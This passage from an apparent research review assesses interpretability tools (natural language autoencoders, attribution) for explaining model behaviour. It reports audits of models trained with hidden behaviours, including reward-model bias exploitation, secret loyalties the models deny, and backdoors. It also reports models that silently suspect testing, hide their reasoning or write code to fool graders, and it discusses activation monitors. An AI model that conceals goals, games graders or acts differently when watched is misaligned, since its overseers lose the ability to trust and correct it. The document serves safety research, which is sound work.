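This formula doesn't include what the model does next. A description earns a high reward if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this doesn't establish that the description's claims are true. A description that only repeated the prompt could score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs produce false claims about the text they describe, although these usually fit its general theme. They also found that claims recurring at several tokens are more reliable.

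Better NLAs have not solved the problem so far. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether it had caused the error, and asked a judge to determine this from the NLA's description. Giving the NLA activations from many layers and earlier tokens and rewarding accurate claims raised its scores on most of their tests, but not on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

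### Testing attribution directly

All three tools describe activations rather than working backward from an output, so these results don't directly test attribution graphs or OpenAI's method of scoring features using pairs of completions. OpenAI's score multiplies the gradient, which measures how strongly the completion depends on a feature's direction, by how far the activation differs from its average along that direction.

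A tool that reads activations can report the second factor but not the first. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding the causal link may require access to the model's weights or circuits.

CHIVE's claims could be used to test this. The simplest test would keep the same sparse autoencoder and feature descriptions, but show the predictor the 15 features with the highest attribution instead of the 15 most active. For the randomNum error, researchers could compute the attribution scores from pairs of responses to the original prompt, one with the wrong range and one with the right range. If the predictor then did better, the improvement would come from the gradients. It is debatable whether gradients are allowed, because the researchers excluded steering and patching for coming close to running the experiment itself. But a gradient from the original prompt only estimates the effects of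 such interventions.

Attribution could score well on this test and still miss some causes. Suppose either of two phrases in a prompt is enough to trigger a behavior, as in the "either" network. Attribution might give both phrases a score of zero, which correctly predicts that removing just one changes nothing. Only an edit that removed both would reveal that they matter, and CHIVE's filters discard edits that change several things at once.

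Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one way to combine an NLA with an intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose second line would end in "rabbit", and the NLA's description of an earlier activation already mentioned the word. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This result links the description to the output, but it has the usual limits of a steering experiment.

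### Models with implanted behaviors

The same kinds of tools had done better in earlier audits, in which an auditor had to find a hidden behavior that researchers had trained into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same model that Anthropic had studied with attribution graphs, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits the biases of reward models. Their auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

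With an NLA, the agent could do this without access to the model's training data, even though the NLA's training text did not include the fictional study that had taught the model about the biases. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic text did not reliably help, because they revealed individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. However, the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agent found. It also gave no benefit when the agent could search only the pretraining documents, where a query for "reward model" led to the fictional study almost immediately. It did help when the agent could search all the training data, because the agent then searched mainly the data from later training stages. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The researchers had changed an earlier grading rule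 to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which favors tools that supply such evidence.

Karvonen and colleagues think implanted behaviors are easier for these tools because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that don't belong in the conversation. An auditor who sees "reward model bias" in a description of a recipe request has an obvious lead. In the randomNum case, the cause was two ordinary words in the prompt, so the descriptions might not have contained anything that looked out of place.

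Success also depends on how researchers implant the behavior. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as secret political loyalties, which the models don't admit to when asked. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of the behavior. The most effective tools used other language models to generate varied prompts for the audited model, without looking inside it.

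*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closer to locating a known cause. It compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original to find the neurons behind backdoors, emergent misalignment and other trained behaviors, and it reports that neurons help an auditor discover what was hidden. This method searches for what training changed and requires the original model, whereas attribution starts from a particular completion. A direct test of attribution on implanted behaviors would give auditors only the fine-tuned model and its unwanted completions, and compare their results with and without the attribution scores.

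### Explanations and monitors

Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The behaviors examined there, such as writing code to fool a grader, are often more sophisticated than misreading a function and may have clearer internal representations. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this difference but don't find their results encouraging for harder cases.

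The researchers tested the claim that tools that read activations are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. They took four behaviors that NLAs had helped explain and described each one to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. For every behavior, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. In such cases, thinking of the right explanation is less difficult than telling it from the others.

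System cards also often describe what a model believed, and the evidence for such descriptions is better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether NLAs can detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspects a test without saying so. In 7 of 16 evaluations, the model never wrote about being tested, yet the NLA indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. It generally did so less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and the rate rose or fell as expected when they steered the model toward or away from the idea of a test. But saying that a model believed it was being tested often implies that it would otherwise have acted differently, which is the kind of claim CHIVE tests.

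Practical demand for both kinds of evidence is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand networks completely toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that models' writing reveals less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) described a similar change a year earlier.

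Lindsey argues that as models reveal less in writing, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect their activations directly. CHIVE's results don't count directly against this use, because a monitor can be valuable if it detects signs of concealment without identifying their cause. The results are more relevant to investigations of real incidents. Lindsey writes that these often depend on identifying which factors in the context drove a model's decision, and the three tools gave no advantage on that question.

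To test claims about what causes a behavior, Karvonen and colleagues recommend changing the prompt or the activations wherever a clean experiment is possible. Otherwise, they recommend treating the tools' output as only suggestive. They also propose separating what a tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript, which most case studies in system cards don't do.
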